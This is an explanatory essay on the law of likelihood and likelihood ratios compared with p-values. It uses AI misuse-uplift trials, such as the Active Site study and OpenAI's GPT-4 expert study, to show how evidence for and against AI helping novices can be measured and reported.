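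The geneticist Anthony Edwards focused on the strength of evidence in his book *Likelihood* (1972). He called the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio "support". The support for a doubling over no effect is −0.85 with 5 successes, 1.1 with 7 and 2.1 with 8. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a scientist can add up the support from successive experiments. Edwards wanted statisticians only to report the support. "The scientist must be the judge of his own hypotheses, not the statistician," he wrote, as quoted in a set of reading notes on Edwards.

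Hacking reviewed Edwards's book in the year it came out, and by then he doubted that the likelihood ratio measured anything. In one of his examples, a captured enemy tank has the serial number 2176, the numbering starts at 1, and every tank is equally likely to be captured. If the enemy made *N* tanks, the probability of capturing that one is 1/*N*, so a total of 2,176 has a higher likelihood than a total of 3,000. The ratio is 3,000/2,176, or about 1.4. One could easily invent an unrelated measurement problem with the same ratio. Hacking had "no inclination" to say that the evidence was equally strong in both, and he knew of no argument, other than a Bayesian one, that it must be. (Fifteen successes out of 50 in the uplift trial also give a ratio of about 1.4 for a doubling over no effect.) *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) accepts that the problem is real but argues that statisticians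 can solve it by recalibrating the ratio.

The biostatistician Richard Royall did not share these doubts. In *Statistical Evidence: A Likelihood Paradigm* (1997), he combined which hypothesis the evidence favours and how strongly into a single law, credited it to Hacking, and used it as the basis for a method of reporting evidence. He also worked out how often a study would produce misleading evidence, meaning a likelihood ratio that strongly favours a false hypothesis. Statisticians who now refer to the law of likelihood usually mean Royall's version.

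### What the data say, what to believe and what to do

Royall thought that statisticians kept confusing three questions: what the data are evidence for, what to believe, and what to do. He illustrated the difference with a patient who tests positive for a disease. The result is evidence that the patient has the disease. If the disease is rare enough, the patient probably still doesn't have it. Treating the patient may still be right if the treatment is harmless and the disease is deadly. These three statements are compatible because they answer different questions. Royall claimed that the law of likelihood answers only the first question.

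The same can happen with an uplift trial. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a new AI model doubles novices' success and a 95% chance that it has no effect. She also judges that leaving a dangerous model unguarded would be ten times as bad as guarding a harmless one. She should therefore require the safeguard if the odds of a doubling are better than 1 to 10. Before the trial they are 1 to 19, so she doesn't require it. In the trial, 7 of the 20 novices succeed.

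- The data favour a doubling over no effect, by 3 to 1.
- She should still believe that the model probably has no effect, because the chance of a doubling has risen only to about 14%.
- She should now require the safeguard, because the odds are about 1 to 6.

A result that was "not significant" has changed which decision is right for the official, who still thinks the model is probably harmless. Another official with the same data might start from a different opinion, or weigh the two mistakes differently, and so reach a different decision, but the two would have no reason to disagree about the likelihood ratio of 3.

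On this view, the main schools of statistics have partly been working on different problems. Bayesians calculate what to believe. The textbook chapter *Likelihoods* points out that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed much of the theory of significance tests, were concerned with how to act. Supporters of the likelihood approach care about what a scientist can show. The chapter quotes two of them, Royall's successors Mark Taper and Subhash Lele, as saying "We do not care what you believe, we barely care what we believe".

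Hacking had already separated support from belief. Barnard quotes him as writing that the better-supported hypothesis is usually the more reasonable one, but that it need not be reasonable to believe even the best-supported one. Barnard thought even the first claim went too far. In a field where simple laws usually hold, he argued, a strange formula may fit the data better than a straight line, yet a sensible scientist may still prefer the line. His example shows why reporting a likelihood ratio of 8 does not mean saying that the hypothesis is probably true.

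### Three black balls

A reader who has never seen a likelihood ratio won't know whether 8 is a large one. Edwards replied that people would learn from use. Hacking found this sensible and compared it to the way someone used to Fahrenheit can learn what 30 degrees Celsius feels like by spending a summer in the south of France. Regulators, however, may see only a few uplift trials a year, which may be too few to learn from in this way.

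To illustrate the strength of evidence, Royall described an urn that contains either only black balls, or black and white balls in equal numbers. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and mixes the balls. The probability of drawing a black ball is 1 if the urn is all black and one half if it is mixed, so each black ball drawn doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of all black. Three black balls in a row give a ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and five give 32. *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (2022) reports that Royall called a ratio of 8 "fairly strong" evidence and a ratio of 32 "strong".

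Eight successes out of 20 favor a doubling over no effect about as strongly as three black balls favor the all-black urn. Seven successes are stronger evidence than one black ball and weaker than two. They would not be much stronger evidence for a different effect size, since they favor even the best-fitting success rate, 35%, over no effect by only 3.4 to 1.

*The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) notes that Royall based his benchmarks on a single urn experiment, and his labels have little else to support them. Other writers label the same numbers differently. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys described ratios up to about 3.2 as worth only a "bare mention" and those from 3.2 to 10 as "substantial". *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* presents his scale alongside Royall's. *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology*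 (2023) calls a ratio of 8 only "moderate" evidence.

Using the benchmarks as cutoffs can also bring back a verdict like the significance test's. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* describes how Royall's thresholds sort results into strong evidence for one hypothesis, strong evidence for the other, and weak evidence. With a threshold of 8, the invented trial provides strong evidence of a doubling over no effect if 8 or more novices succeed, and strong evidence of no effect over a doubling if 3 or fewer do. Between 4 and 7 successes, the evidence is weak. The label therefore changes from weak to strong evidence of a doubling between 7 and 8 successes, where the significance verdict also changed.

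Royall's three classes are still better than two because they separate weak evidence from strong evidence for no effect, while "not significant" covers both. His thresholds also don't change with the size of the trial or with how many times the researchers looked at the data, though critics consider the latter a fault. But a press release that gave only the words "fairly strong evidence" would discard most of the information, just as "significant" does. *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* treats the benchmarks as an aid to communication and the ratio as a continuous measure. That seems right, so the ratio has to appear next to the verbal label.

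### Why accept the law?

The most persuasive argument for the law comes from Bayes' theorem, although many of its defenders are not Bayesians. For any two hypotheses, the theorem gives

odds of A over B after the data = likelihood ratio × odds of A over B before the data.

Suppose data are evidence for A over B if they should raise the odds of A over B, and the strength of the evidence is the factor by which the odds should rise. The law of likelihood then follows. The factor doesn't depend on the prior odds. If a doubling and no effect are the only possibilities, 7 successes should triple the odds of a doubling, which raises its probability from 10% to 25%, from 50% to 75%, or from 90% to 96%, depending on the prior.

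The theorem is simple mathematics. The assumption about strength is more open to dispute, since one could instead measure strength by the percentage-point change in probability. That change would depend on what each reader believed beforehand, so a trial report could not give one figure for everyone. The likelihood ratio does not depend on those beliefs. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* calls it the part of the theorem that "describes the evidence provided by the experiment itself".

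Edwards and Royall could not rely on this argument, because it requires hypotheses to have probabilities. Edwards said that he had no degrees of belief in the genetic hypotheses he studied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that "likelihoodists", who want to report only objective likelihoods, cannot derive the law from Bayes' theorem and have to adopt it as an axiom. The second part of the law therefore looks weaker than the first to anyone who rejects priors altogether, which was Hacking's complaint. This matters less for a team reporting an uplift trial, because any reader who has a prior will need the likelihood ratio to update it, even if the team has no prior of its own.

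A second argument is that a good measure of evidence should be able to favour the null hypothesis, here that AI has no effect, when it is true. The usual significance test cannot do this. In the invented trial, its result is the same for every count from 0 to 7 successes, while the likelihood ratio runs from 315 to 1 in favour of no effect at 0 successes to 3 to 1 in favour of a doubling at 7. Swapping the two hypotheses simply inverts the ratio, so the choice of which to call the null does not affect the comparison.

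Significance tests can also be applied to other hypotheses. If 5 novices succeed, a test of "AI doubles success" gives a p-value of 0.13, compared with 0.37 for a test of no effect. This correctly suggests that no effect fits the result better. But the two p-values don't measure how much better, because each includes the probabilities of results that didn't occur, and the two tests include different ones. The test of no effect adds the probabilities of 6 to 20 successes to the probability of 5, while the test of a doubling adds those of 0 to 4.

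In misuse trials, the law of likelihood can support a null hypothesis only relative to a specific alternative. Five successes favour no effect over a doubling, but they also slightly favour a success rate of 25% over no effect, by 1.2 to 1. Researchers who say their data favour "no uplift" therefore have to say which uplift they compared it with. A result that is strong evidence against a doubling may be no evidence against a 25% increase.

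Likelihood ratios are also easy to combine. If two trials are independent, the probability of both results under a hypothesis is the product of their separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratio for both is the product of their separate ratios. Suppose five teams each run the invented trial and count 7 successes, so none of them reaches significance. The combined ratio is 3.04 to the fifth power, or about 260 to 1 in favour of a doubling over no effect. One team that tested 100 novices and counted 35 successes would get the same ratio, and the strength of the evidence arguably shouldn't depend on how many teams shared the work. P-values are harder to combine, because the product of five p-values is not a p-value.

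Multiplication also works when the results disagree. Four trials with 5, 6, 7 and 8 successes have ratios of 0.43, 1.1, 3.0 and 8.1, which multiply to about 12. A reader who knew only that one result was significant and three were not would have no obvious way to arrive at a combined figure.

Missing trials can distort the product. If the teams with 5 and 6 successes never published, a reader would combine the other two trials and get a ratio of 25, twice the ratio from all four. The trials must also test the same pair of hypotheses. "AI doubles success" can apply to tasks with different unaided success rates, as long as researchers know those rates. But trials of a 2025 model and a 2026 model test different claims unless we assume that the models are equally helpful.

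Independence matters within a trial too, because the ratio for 20 novices is the product of 20 ratios, one for each novice. Suppose the novices had worked in ten pairs and shared everything with their partners, so that both members of a pair succeeded or both failed. Eight successes would then amount to four successful pairs out of ten, and the ratio for a doubling would be 2.8 instead of 8.1. Nerlove makes the general point that a likelihood exists only within a particular statistical model, and that a similar model may give quite different likelihoods. The law ranks hypotheses on the assumption that the rest of the model is right. It can't be used to detect a wrong model, so researchers have to check the model by other means.

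### The likelihood principle and the likelihood-ratio test

The law of likelihood is distinct from the likelihood principle, which holds that, within a statistical model, the likelihoods contain all the information the data provide about the merits of the hypotheses. The principle is a criterion for when two sets of data are equivalent as evidence. For example, suppose one team plans to test 20 novices and finds that 7 succeed. Another plans to test until 13 novices have failed, which happens with the twentieth novice, after 7 successes. The p-value is 0.087 for the first team and 0.068 for the second, because p-values also depend on results that could have occurred but didn't, and those differ between the two plans. The likelihood ratio for any two success rates is the same for both teams, so under the principle their evidence is equivalent.

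The likelihood principle alone doesn't settle which hypothesis the evidence favours, or by how much. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) distinguishes it from two laws of likelihood. The "weak" law covers only which hypothesis the evidence favours, and the "strong" law adds that the likelihood ratio measures how much. The strong law implies the principle, because if every pair of hypotheses has the same ratio on two sets of data, the two sets are equally strong evidence. The principle doesn't imply the strong law, because someone could accept that the likelihoods contain all the evidence and still measure its strength in some other way.

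The likelihood-ratio test is a significance test, despite its name. It uses the same ratio but judges it by how often so large a ratio would occur if AI had no effect. Pearson and Neyman explained why in 1930, in a passage that *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) quotes. To separate small ratios from large ones, they wrote, we must know "how often such values appear" when the hypothesis under test is true. The cutoff therefore comes from the false-alarm rate, and the result of the test depends partly on outcomes that nobody observed. Royall instead applied fixed thresholds to the observed ratio.

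When the false-alarm rate is capped at 5%, the likelihood ratio needed to reject no effect in favour of a doubling falls as trials grow. It has to reach 8.1 in a trial of 20 novices, but only 3.7 in a trial of 50. In a trial of 100, 28 successes are enough to reject no effect, with a p-value of 0.034. Yet the ratio for that result is 0.27, which means the data were 3.7 times as probable under no effect as under a doubling.

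A defender of the test could fairly reply that researchers with 100 novices should choose a stricter threshold, since they would still hardly ever miss a doubling. The data also support the test's suggestion that AI had some effect, because the same 28 successes favour a success rate of 28% over no effect by 6.3 to 1. But a report that gave both ratios would show readers that the data point to a modest benefit and away from a doubling, and the word "significant" conveys neither. *Likelihood Ratio Test and the Evidential Approach for 2 × 2 Tables* explains that a significance test has the same risk of a false alarm however many people take part, whereas under the law of likelihood the risk of ending up with weak or misleading evidence falls as the trial gets larger.

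## Likelihood ratios worked out from trial counts

In the invented trial, the unaided success rate was known. A real trial has two unknowns, the effect of the AI and the difficulty of the task, and researchers only want to know the effect. Statisticians call the difficulty a nuisance parameter because it influences the data but isn't what they are studying. How they handle it can greatly change the likelihood ratio.

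Neither Active Site nor OpenAI reported likelihood ratios for its comparisons, so this section calculates them from the published counts. *p‐Values Are Not Evidence* did something similar in ecology. It examined 130 articles from five journals and used the reported test statistics to check whether a likelihood ratio would support the same conclusion as the p-value.

### Ten ways to divide nine successes

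In the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, and 5 of 76 without it. Suppose that a novice with only the internet has odds *o* of finishing, and that AI multiplies those odds by an odds ratio *R*. If the novices work independently, the probability of *k* successes with AI and 9 − *k* without it is

C(77, *k*) × C(76, 9 − *k*) × *R*^*k* × *o*^9 ÷ [(1 + *Ro*)^77 × (1 + *o*)^76].

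We don't know *o*. But every part of the expression that contains *o* is the same for all ten ways of dividing nine successes between the arms. If we take the total of nine as given and ask only how the successes fell, those parts cancel:

P(*k* with AI, given nine in total) = C(77, *k*) × C(76, 9 − *k*) × *R*^*k* ÷ (the sum of the same product over all ten splits).

The difficulty of the task has dropped out, and only the odds ratio is left.

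| Successes with AI, out of nine | Probability if no effect | Probability if odds ratio is 2 | Probability if odds ratio is 3 | One-sided p-value | Likelihood ratio, no effect over odds ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 1.000 | 38 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.001 | <0.001 | 0.999 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.984 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0.161 | 0.034 | 0.009 | 0.920 | 4.8 |
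| **4 (observed)** | **0.251** | **0.105** | **0.041** | **0.759** | **2.4** |
| 5 | 0.254 | 0.213 | 0.124 | 0.508 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.280 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.069 | 0.231 | 0.303 | 0.086 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 0.108 | 0.212 | 0.018 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

The p-value that Hong and colleagues published, 0.759, is the sum of the probabilities in the "no effect" column for four to nine successes. About two-thirds of that sum comes from splits that did not occur. The likelihood ratio uses only the row for the observed split, which had a probability of 0.251 if AI had no effect and 0.105 if AI doubled the odds. The data therefore favour no effect by 2.4 to 1.

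The data give less support to hypotheses of larger effects. Active Site's planned success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% correspond to an odds ratio of 2.93, and the forecasters' rates of 12% and 27% correspond to an odds ratio of 2.71.

| Effect compared with no effect | Odds ratio | Ratio in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the odds | 2 | 2.4 |
| Forecasters' expectation | 2.71 | 4.7 |
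| Active Site's planning assumption | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| AI triples the odds | 3 | 6.1 |

So the data favour no effect over each of these hypotheses, but none of the ratios reaches 8, Royall's benchmark for fairly strong evidence. On the verbal scale in *Likelihood Ratio Test and the Evidential Approach for 2 × 2 Tables*, where 2.7 is weak evidence and 7.4 moderate, the ratio for no effect against a doubling falls just short of weak. The ratio would exceed 8 only against a hypothesised odds ratio above about 3.3.

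The data also barely distinguish no effect from the possibility that AI hinders people. They favour no effect over a halving of the odds by only 1.1 to 1, and the best-fitting odds ratio, 0.78, beats no effect by 1.07 to 1. Royall suggested reporting a range of values to make this visible. His "1/8 interval" contains every value that the best-fitting value beats by a factor of less than 8. According to a passage quoted in *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (2022), he thought this interval had the meaning people often mistakenly give to a confidence interval, which is that it contains the values the sample "does not represent evidence against". For Active Site's primary endpoint, the interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.18 to 3.2.

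With only nine successes, the trial was unlikely to produce a strong ratio whatever the truth. Moving one success from the control arm to the AI arm halves the ratio in the last column of the first table. Fairly strong evidence for a doubling of the odds would have required all nine successes to fall in the AI arm, which had a 2% chance of happening if AI did double the odds. Eight out of nine would have been statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.018, but the ratio in favour of a doubling would have been only 6.7. Fairly strong evidence for no effect would have required two or fewer successes in the AI arm, which had an 8% chance of happening if AI did nothing. A trial two and a half times as large with the same success rates would have favoured no effect over a doubling by slightly more than 8 to 1.

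### Treating the control rate as known

There is a quicker calculation that looks reasonable and gives a very different answer. The control arm's success rate was 5 out of 76, or 6.6%. If we treat that as the true unaided rate, a doubling of the success rate means 13.2% with AI, and the formula from the invented trial gives

(0.066/0.132)^4 × (0.934/0.868)^73 ≈ 13

in favour of no effect. This would pass Royall's benchmark comfortably. But the control arm is nearly the same size as the AI arm and just as subject to luck. By the Wilson method, which Hong and colleagues use for the rate in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the unaided rate runs from about 3% to 14%. The ratio changes greatly within that range.

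| Unaided rate, if known | Rate with AI, if doubled | Ratio for 4 of 77, no effect over doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 0.6 |
| 4% | 8% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 13 |
| 10% | 20% | 340 |
| 12% | 24% | 2,800 |

Every row uses the same four successes. At 3% the data slightly favour a doubling, but at 12%, the rate the forecasters expected without AI, they overwhelmingly favour no effect.

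The figure of 13 is too high because it fixes the unaided success rate at 6.6%, the rate observed in the control arm. If AI doubles the success rate, the unaided rate could instead be about 3.9%. The control arm would then have had more successes than expected (five rather than about three) and the AI arm fewer (four rather than about six), but neither difference would be surprising. If we give each hypothesis the unaided rate that best fits the data from both arms, the ratio for no effect over a doubling of the success rate falls from 13 to 2.6.

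Active Site's planning assumptions give a far more extreme example. If the unaided rate is 18.8%, four successes out of 77 favour "18.8% with AI" over "40.4% with AI" by about 300 million to 1. Anyone who saw only that ratio would conclude that the trial had settled the question.

At a success rate of 40.4%, about 31 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, and at 18.8%, about 14 would have. Only four did. The probability of exactly four is about 1 in 2,400 if the rate is 18.8% and about 1 in 700 billion if it is 40.4%. Both rates predicted far too many successes, and the ratio of 300 million measures how much worse the 40.4% prediction was. A success rate of 5.9% in both arms beats the planned no-effect hypothesis, 18.8% in both arms, by about 49,000 to 1. A doubling from 3.9% to 7.8% also beats it, by about 19,000 to 1. A careless or dishonest author could therefore take the same nine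 successes and report overwhelming evidence for either no effect or a doubling. In each case the winning hypothesis is favored because its success rates better match the difficulty of the task, which tells us little about whether AI helps.

### Conditional and profile likelihood

*The Concept of Statistical Evidence* treats nuisance parameters as a serious objection to any theory that relies on the likelihood alone. The law of likelihood applies only to simple hypotheses, and "AI doubles the odds" isn't simple unless it also specifies the unaided rate. Supporters of the law have several ways to remove the unknown rate, and two of them suit trials like these.

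The ratio of 2.4 comes from a conditional likelihood, which takes the total number of successes as given and uses only their division between the arms. It ignores any information the total itself might contain about the effect. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015) examined how much information this is in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*. In their example, two groups of ten people have four successes in total. If we know only the total, the estimated odds ratio could be zero, 7/27, 1, 27/7 or infinite, depending on the split. Each value that favours one treatment has a mirror image that favours the other, so the total gives almost no information about which treatment is better. They found a little more information in the total when the groups were of unequal size, but Active Site's arms differ by only one person.

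Profile likelihood keeps all the data. For each possible effect, it finds the unaided rate that makes the observed counts most probable and uses that probability as the effect's likelihood. This reduced the ratio from 13 to 2.6. For an odds ratio of 2, the profile and conditional methods give 2.38 and 2.39, so the choice between them hardly matters for this trial. It can matter in smaller samples or in models with many unknowns. Profile likelihood treats the best-fitting value of each unknown as if it were certain, and Choi and colleagues warn that with many unknowns the estimate may be biased and the interval too narrow. Statisticians have developed corrections for this. Others prefer to average over the possible unaided rates, which requires them to choose weights.

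The conditional method is also available only for special classes of model, and only if the quantity of interest enters the model in the right form, as *Likelihood inference in the presence of nuisance parameters* explains. In a trial with two arms and a yes-or-no outcome, it can be used for the odds ratio but not the risk ratio. Profile likelihood can be used for both.

The choice of scale matters because the effect the researchers planned for is a different hypothesis on each one. An increase from 18.8% to 40.4% multiplies the odds of success by 2.93 but the success rate by only 2.15. Success turned out to be so rare that an odds ratio of 2.93 would nearly triple the success rate, which is a larger effect than a risk ratio of 2.15. The likelihood ratio in favor of no effect is 5.7 against the planned odds ratio but only 3.0 against the planned risk ratio.

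For molecular cloning, the likelihood ratio depends heavily on whether the planned effect is expressed as an odds ratio or a risk ratio. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 58.5% of novices would succeed at cloning without AI and 85.5% with it, which is an odds ratio of 4.18 or a risk ratio of 1.46. In the trial, 12 of 77 succeeded with AI and 14 of 76 without. By profile likelihood, these results favour no effect over the planned odds ratio by about 900 to 1, and over the planned risk ratio by 2.9 to 1. Applied to the control arm's 18% success rate, the odds ratio gives 49% with AI and the risk ratio gives 27%. The planners expected a much easier task, and their assumption doesn't determine which rate they would have predicted for this one. The figure of 900 is calculated correctly, but it is good evidence only against a very large effect on cloning. The results favour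 no effect over an odds ratio of 2 by 7.6 to 1. This is still stronger evidence than the primary endpoint provides, because 26 people succeeded at cloning and only nine finished all three tasks.

The ratios for separate tasks should not be multiplied, because the same people attempted all of them and nobody could begin virus production without first succeeding at cell culture.

### The largest ratio that any effect could earn

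In cell culture, 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 succeeded without it. Whether the difference was significant depended on the choice of test. Hong and colleagues preregistered a test that uses a normal approximation, but replaced it with Fisher's exact test before they knew who was in which arm, because the approximation is unreliable when few people succeed. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.059. The original test would have given about 0.04, and its approximation is adequate for cell culture, where 95 people succeeded.

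Choi and colleagues found the same problem when comparing 1 success out of 10 with 5 out of 10, for which standard methods gave p-values from 0.049 to 0.143. They trace the disagreement to possible results that didn't occur. Two groups of ten can produce 121 different pairs of counts, but only seven if the total number of successes is fixed at six, so a p-value that fixes the total sums fewer, larger probabilities. The likelihoods were nearly the same whether or not the total was fixed.

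If nobody has said how large the effect should be, one option is to calculate the highest ratio that any effect could achieve over no effect. *Likelihood Ratio Test and the Evidential Approach for 2 × 2 Tables* gives a formula for this. A two-arm trial has four counts, the successes and failures in each arm. For each count, divide the observed number by the number expected if both arms had the same success rate, and raise the result to the power of the observed number. Then multiply the four results. For cell culture, the expected numbers are 47.8 successes and 29.2 failures with AI, and 47.2 and 28.8 without it, so the largest ratio is

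(53/47.8)^53 × (24/29.2)^24 × (42/47.2)^42 × (34/28.8)^34 ≈ 4.5.

The likelihood ratio for an effect of any size over no effect is at most 4.5 to 1 on these data. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 51 of 64 succeeded in one group and 40 of 64 in the other, which gives a maximum ratio of about 10 to 1.

These figures are upper limits and overstate the evidence, because each is calculated for the effect that matches the observed counts exactly, which nobody could have specified before seeing them. Some effect always fits the counts at least as well as no effect does, so the maximum ratio can never fall below 1 and can never favour no effect, even when AI provides no help.

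*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) discusses Royall's illustration of the problem with a deck of cards. Someone turns over a card from a shuffled deck, and it is the ace of diamonds. This had a probability of 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the deck is normal, so the likelihood ratio for the trick deck over the normal one is 52. Any other card would have given the same ratio for a trick deck made up of that card. Royall accepted that the card was strong evidence for the trick deck over a normal one, and said that people who remained unconvinced had strong prior beliefs against it. Critics of the law think he conceded too much. Either way, a report that picks the best-fitting hypothesis after seeing the data will tend to make them look more decisive than they are.

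Naming an effect in advance avoids this problem, and Active Site did so. Its planning figures for cell culture were 53% without AI and 58% with it, an odds ratio of 1.22.

| Cell culture results | p-value | Largest possible ratio over no effect | Ratio for an odds ratio of 2 | Ratio for the planned odds ratio of 1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.059 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Regular attenders | 0.025 | 10 | 9.4 | 2.7 |

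The likelihood ratio for the planned effect over no effect is 2.4 to 1 among all participants and 2.7 to 1 among regular attenders. It hardly changes, even though only the attenders' result is statistically significant. The planned effect, an improvement of five percentage points, is so close to no effect that a trial of this size could never have distinguished well between the two. The attenders' result is fairly strong evidence for a doubling of the odds over no effect, at 9.4 to 1. But nobody had proposed a doubling for cell culture beforehand, and the 9.4 to 1 ratio depends on leaving out 25 of the people who were randomly assigned.

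A p-value near the usual threshold similarly limits the strength of the evidence. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) shows that if a two-sided p-value is 0.05 and the sample is not too small, the likelihood ratio for any success rate over the null hypothesis cannot be much more than 6.8. For realistic alternatives, the ratio will often be several times smaller than the maximum. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, for which a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a maximum of only about 3.9 by the normal approximation. Fisher's exact test is stricter than the approximation, so the cell culture result could have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 without reaching significance.

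A maximum is still useful when it is small. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) notes that a low value of a similar bound shows that the evidence is weak, but a high value is harder to interpret because the true figure may be far below it. The maximum for OpenAI's experts is low enough to show that the evidence is weak, but we can't say much about the regular attenders' 10 until we know which effect is in question.

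Marcus called it "eye-opening" that 4 of 25 experts reached the threshold score on one task with GPT-4, compared with 1 of 25 without it. On these counts, the likelihood ratio for any effect over no effect is at most 2.9, which is the ratio for exactly that fourfold increase. For a doubling of the odds, it is 2.2. The fourfold figure fairly describes what happened among these 50 people, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4, and weaker still because Marcus chose it from ten comparisons. OpenAI had tested each comparison with a method that does not fix the total number of successes, and found none significant.

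The counts don't support reassurance either. They slightly favour a fourfold increase over no effect, and a study of 100 experts with the same success rates would have squared the maximum likelihood ratio, to 8.4. They also cover only one task and one cutoff. Marcus thought OpenAI should have tested the experts' average accuracy, but a likelihood ratio for that would require the individual scores.

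## Claims that cover a range of effects

Active Site's nine successes favour no effect over a doubling of the odds by 2.4 to 1, and over a tripling by 6.1 to 1. Most regulators would instead want to know whether AI helps novices at all, or whether it helps them by less than some worrying amount. Both claims are composite hypotheses, meaning that each covers a range of effects rather than a single value such as a doubling. According to *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013), Royall held that the law of likelihood does not in general apply to such hypotheses.

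The statistician David Bickel explains that supporters of the law of likelihood restricted it to simple hypotheses mainly to avoid choosing a prior. In these trials, choosing a prior would mean giving a weight to each possible amount of help. Comparing two simple hypotheses requires no such weights, and the Bayes factor is just the likelihood ratio.

### The ace of spades

The law of likelihood can give strange results when the claims being compared overlap. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, discusses an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. Someone draws a card from an ordinary deck and reveals only that it is a spade. The probability of a spade is 1 if the card is the ace of spades and 1/2 if the card is black, so the likelihood ratio favours the ace hypothesis over the black hypothesis by 2 to 1. But the evidence proves that the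 card is black, while leaving only a 1 in 13 chance that it is the ace. Titelbaum thinks the law is wrong here, because evidence that proves one hypothesis should favour it over one that remains in doubt.

A report on an uplift trial could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that 8 of 20 novices succeed in the invented trial, where 20% would succeed unaided. This result has a probability of 0.180 if AI doubles the success rate. For "AI raises the success rate", we could average the probability over all rates from 20% to 100%, weighted equally, which gives 0.059. The data then favour "AI doubles success" over "AI raises success" by 3.1 to 1. Yet doubling success is one way of raising it, so the first claim cannot be more probable than the second. An official who used the ratio to judge which claim is more probable would wrongly choose the first.

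One reply, which Titelbaum attributes to the philosophers Jake Chandler and Greg Gandenberger, is that the law should compare only hypotheses that exclude each other. A card can be both black and the ace of spades, so on this view the law does not apply to those two hypotheses. In *Contrastive Confirmation*, Chandler (2013) considers four accounts of how evidence can support one hypothesis over another, and prefers the law of likelihood.

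In uplift trials, researchers should compare claims that exclude each other, such as "less than double" and "double or more", and never "doubles" with "raises". But this doesn't solve the whole problem. If we change "raises" to "raises by some amount other than a doubling", the claims no longer overlap, but the likelihood ratio is still 3.1 because removing one rate from a continuous range doesn't change the average likelihood. The broader claim does badly because much of its weight is on success rates of 70% or more, which are very implausible given 8 successes out of 20.

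Titelbaum has a counterexample that also satisfies the rule. In the card game Hearts, a player is about to receive a card. The two of hearts would mildly annoy him, while any other heart or the queen of spades would make him angry. The other 38 cards are harmless. Someone glimpses that the card is a heart. The probability of a heart is 1 if he will be mildly annoyed and 12/13 if he will be angry, so the law slightly favours mild annoyance, but Titelbaum's intuition is that a heart favours anger.

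The law has a better defence here than he allows. Before the glimpse, 13 cards would have made the player angry and one would have mildly annoyed him. The glimpse ruled out one of the 13, the queen of spades, so the odds of anger against mild annoyance fell slightly, from 13 to one to 12 to one, as the ratio implies. The intuition probably comes from the harmless cards, which the glimpse also ruled out. The odds of anger against everything else rose 36-fold, and those of mild annoyance only about fourfold. Uplift reports need the same care about which claims are being compared, since data that strongly favour a doubling over a tripling may be neutral between a doubling and no effect.

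The philosopher Elliott Sober defends the law differently. He accepts the Bayesian answer in card games, where the deck determines the prior probabilities, and uses the law of likelihood only when there are no objective priors. Titelbaum replies that taking a few unknown cards out of the deck would remove the objective priors without changing anyone's intuition about the examples. He also asks why we should trust the law in cases where we can't check its answers if it fails in the cases where we can. Uplift trials have no objective priors, because nobody knows how often new AI models double novices' success. Any method for handling ranges of effects will therefore need some assumption that a reader could dispute.

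### Using the best-fitting effect

One method judges each range by its best-fitting member, which avoids having to choose weights. In *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, Bickel (2012) connects this to "inference to the best explanation", the idea that we should prefer the hypothesis that best explains the data. According to *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology*, Zhang and Zhang independently proposed the same rule, known as the generalized law of likelihood.

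*Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) derives a general law of this kind from axioms. One axiom, which is hard to reject, is that data favouring a specific claim over a rival also favour any broader claim that follows from it. For example, data that favour "AI doubles success" over "AI has no effect" must also favour "AI helps" over "AI has no effect".

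For Active Site's core tasks, the best-fitting odds ratio is 0.78, which represents the claim "AI does not help". The claim "AI helps" is represented by the best-fitting odds ratio in its range, which is barely above 1. The data favour "AI does not help" by only 1.07 to 1, so they are almost neutral on whether AI helps. They favour an odds ratio below 2 over one of 2 or more by 2.5 to 1, and an odds ratio below 3 over one of 3 or more by 6.6 to 1. For cell culture, the data favour "AI helps" over "AI does not help" by 4.5 to 1. These ratios are relevant to the questions regulators ask, and calculating them does not require choosing a prior.

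The main disadvantage of such ratios, as *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* points out, is that researchers can't combine them by multiplying. Suppose two teams run the invented trial, and one counts 8 successes and the other 2. In the first trial, the best-fitting helpful effect is a doubling, which beats no effect by 8.1 to 1. In the second, the best-fitting helpful effect is too small to notice, so the ratio is 1. Together, the trials had 10 successes out of 40, a rate of 25%, and the best ratio for that result is only 1.3. Multiplying the two separate ratios instead gives 8.1, which looks like fairly strong evidence that AI helps. The product is too high because multiplying allows the AI to have a different effect in each trial.

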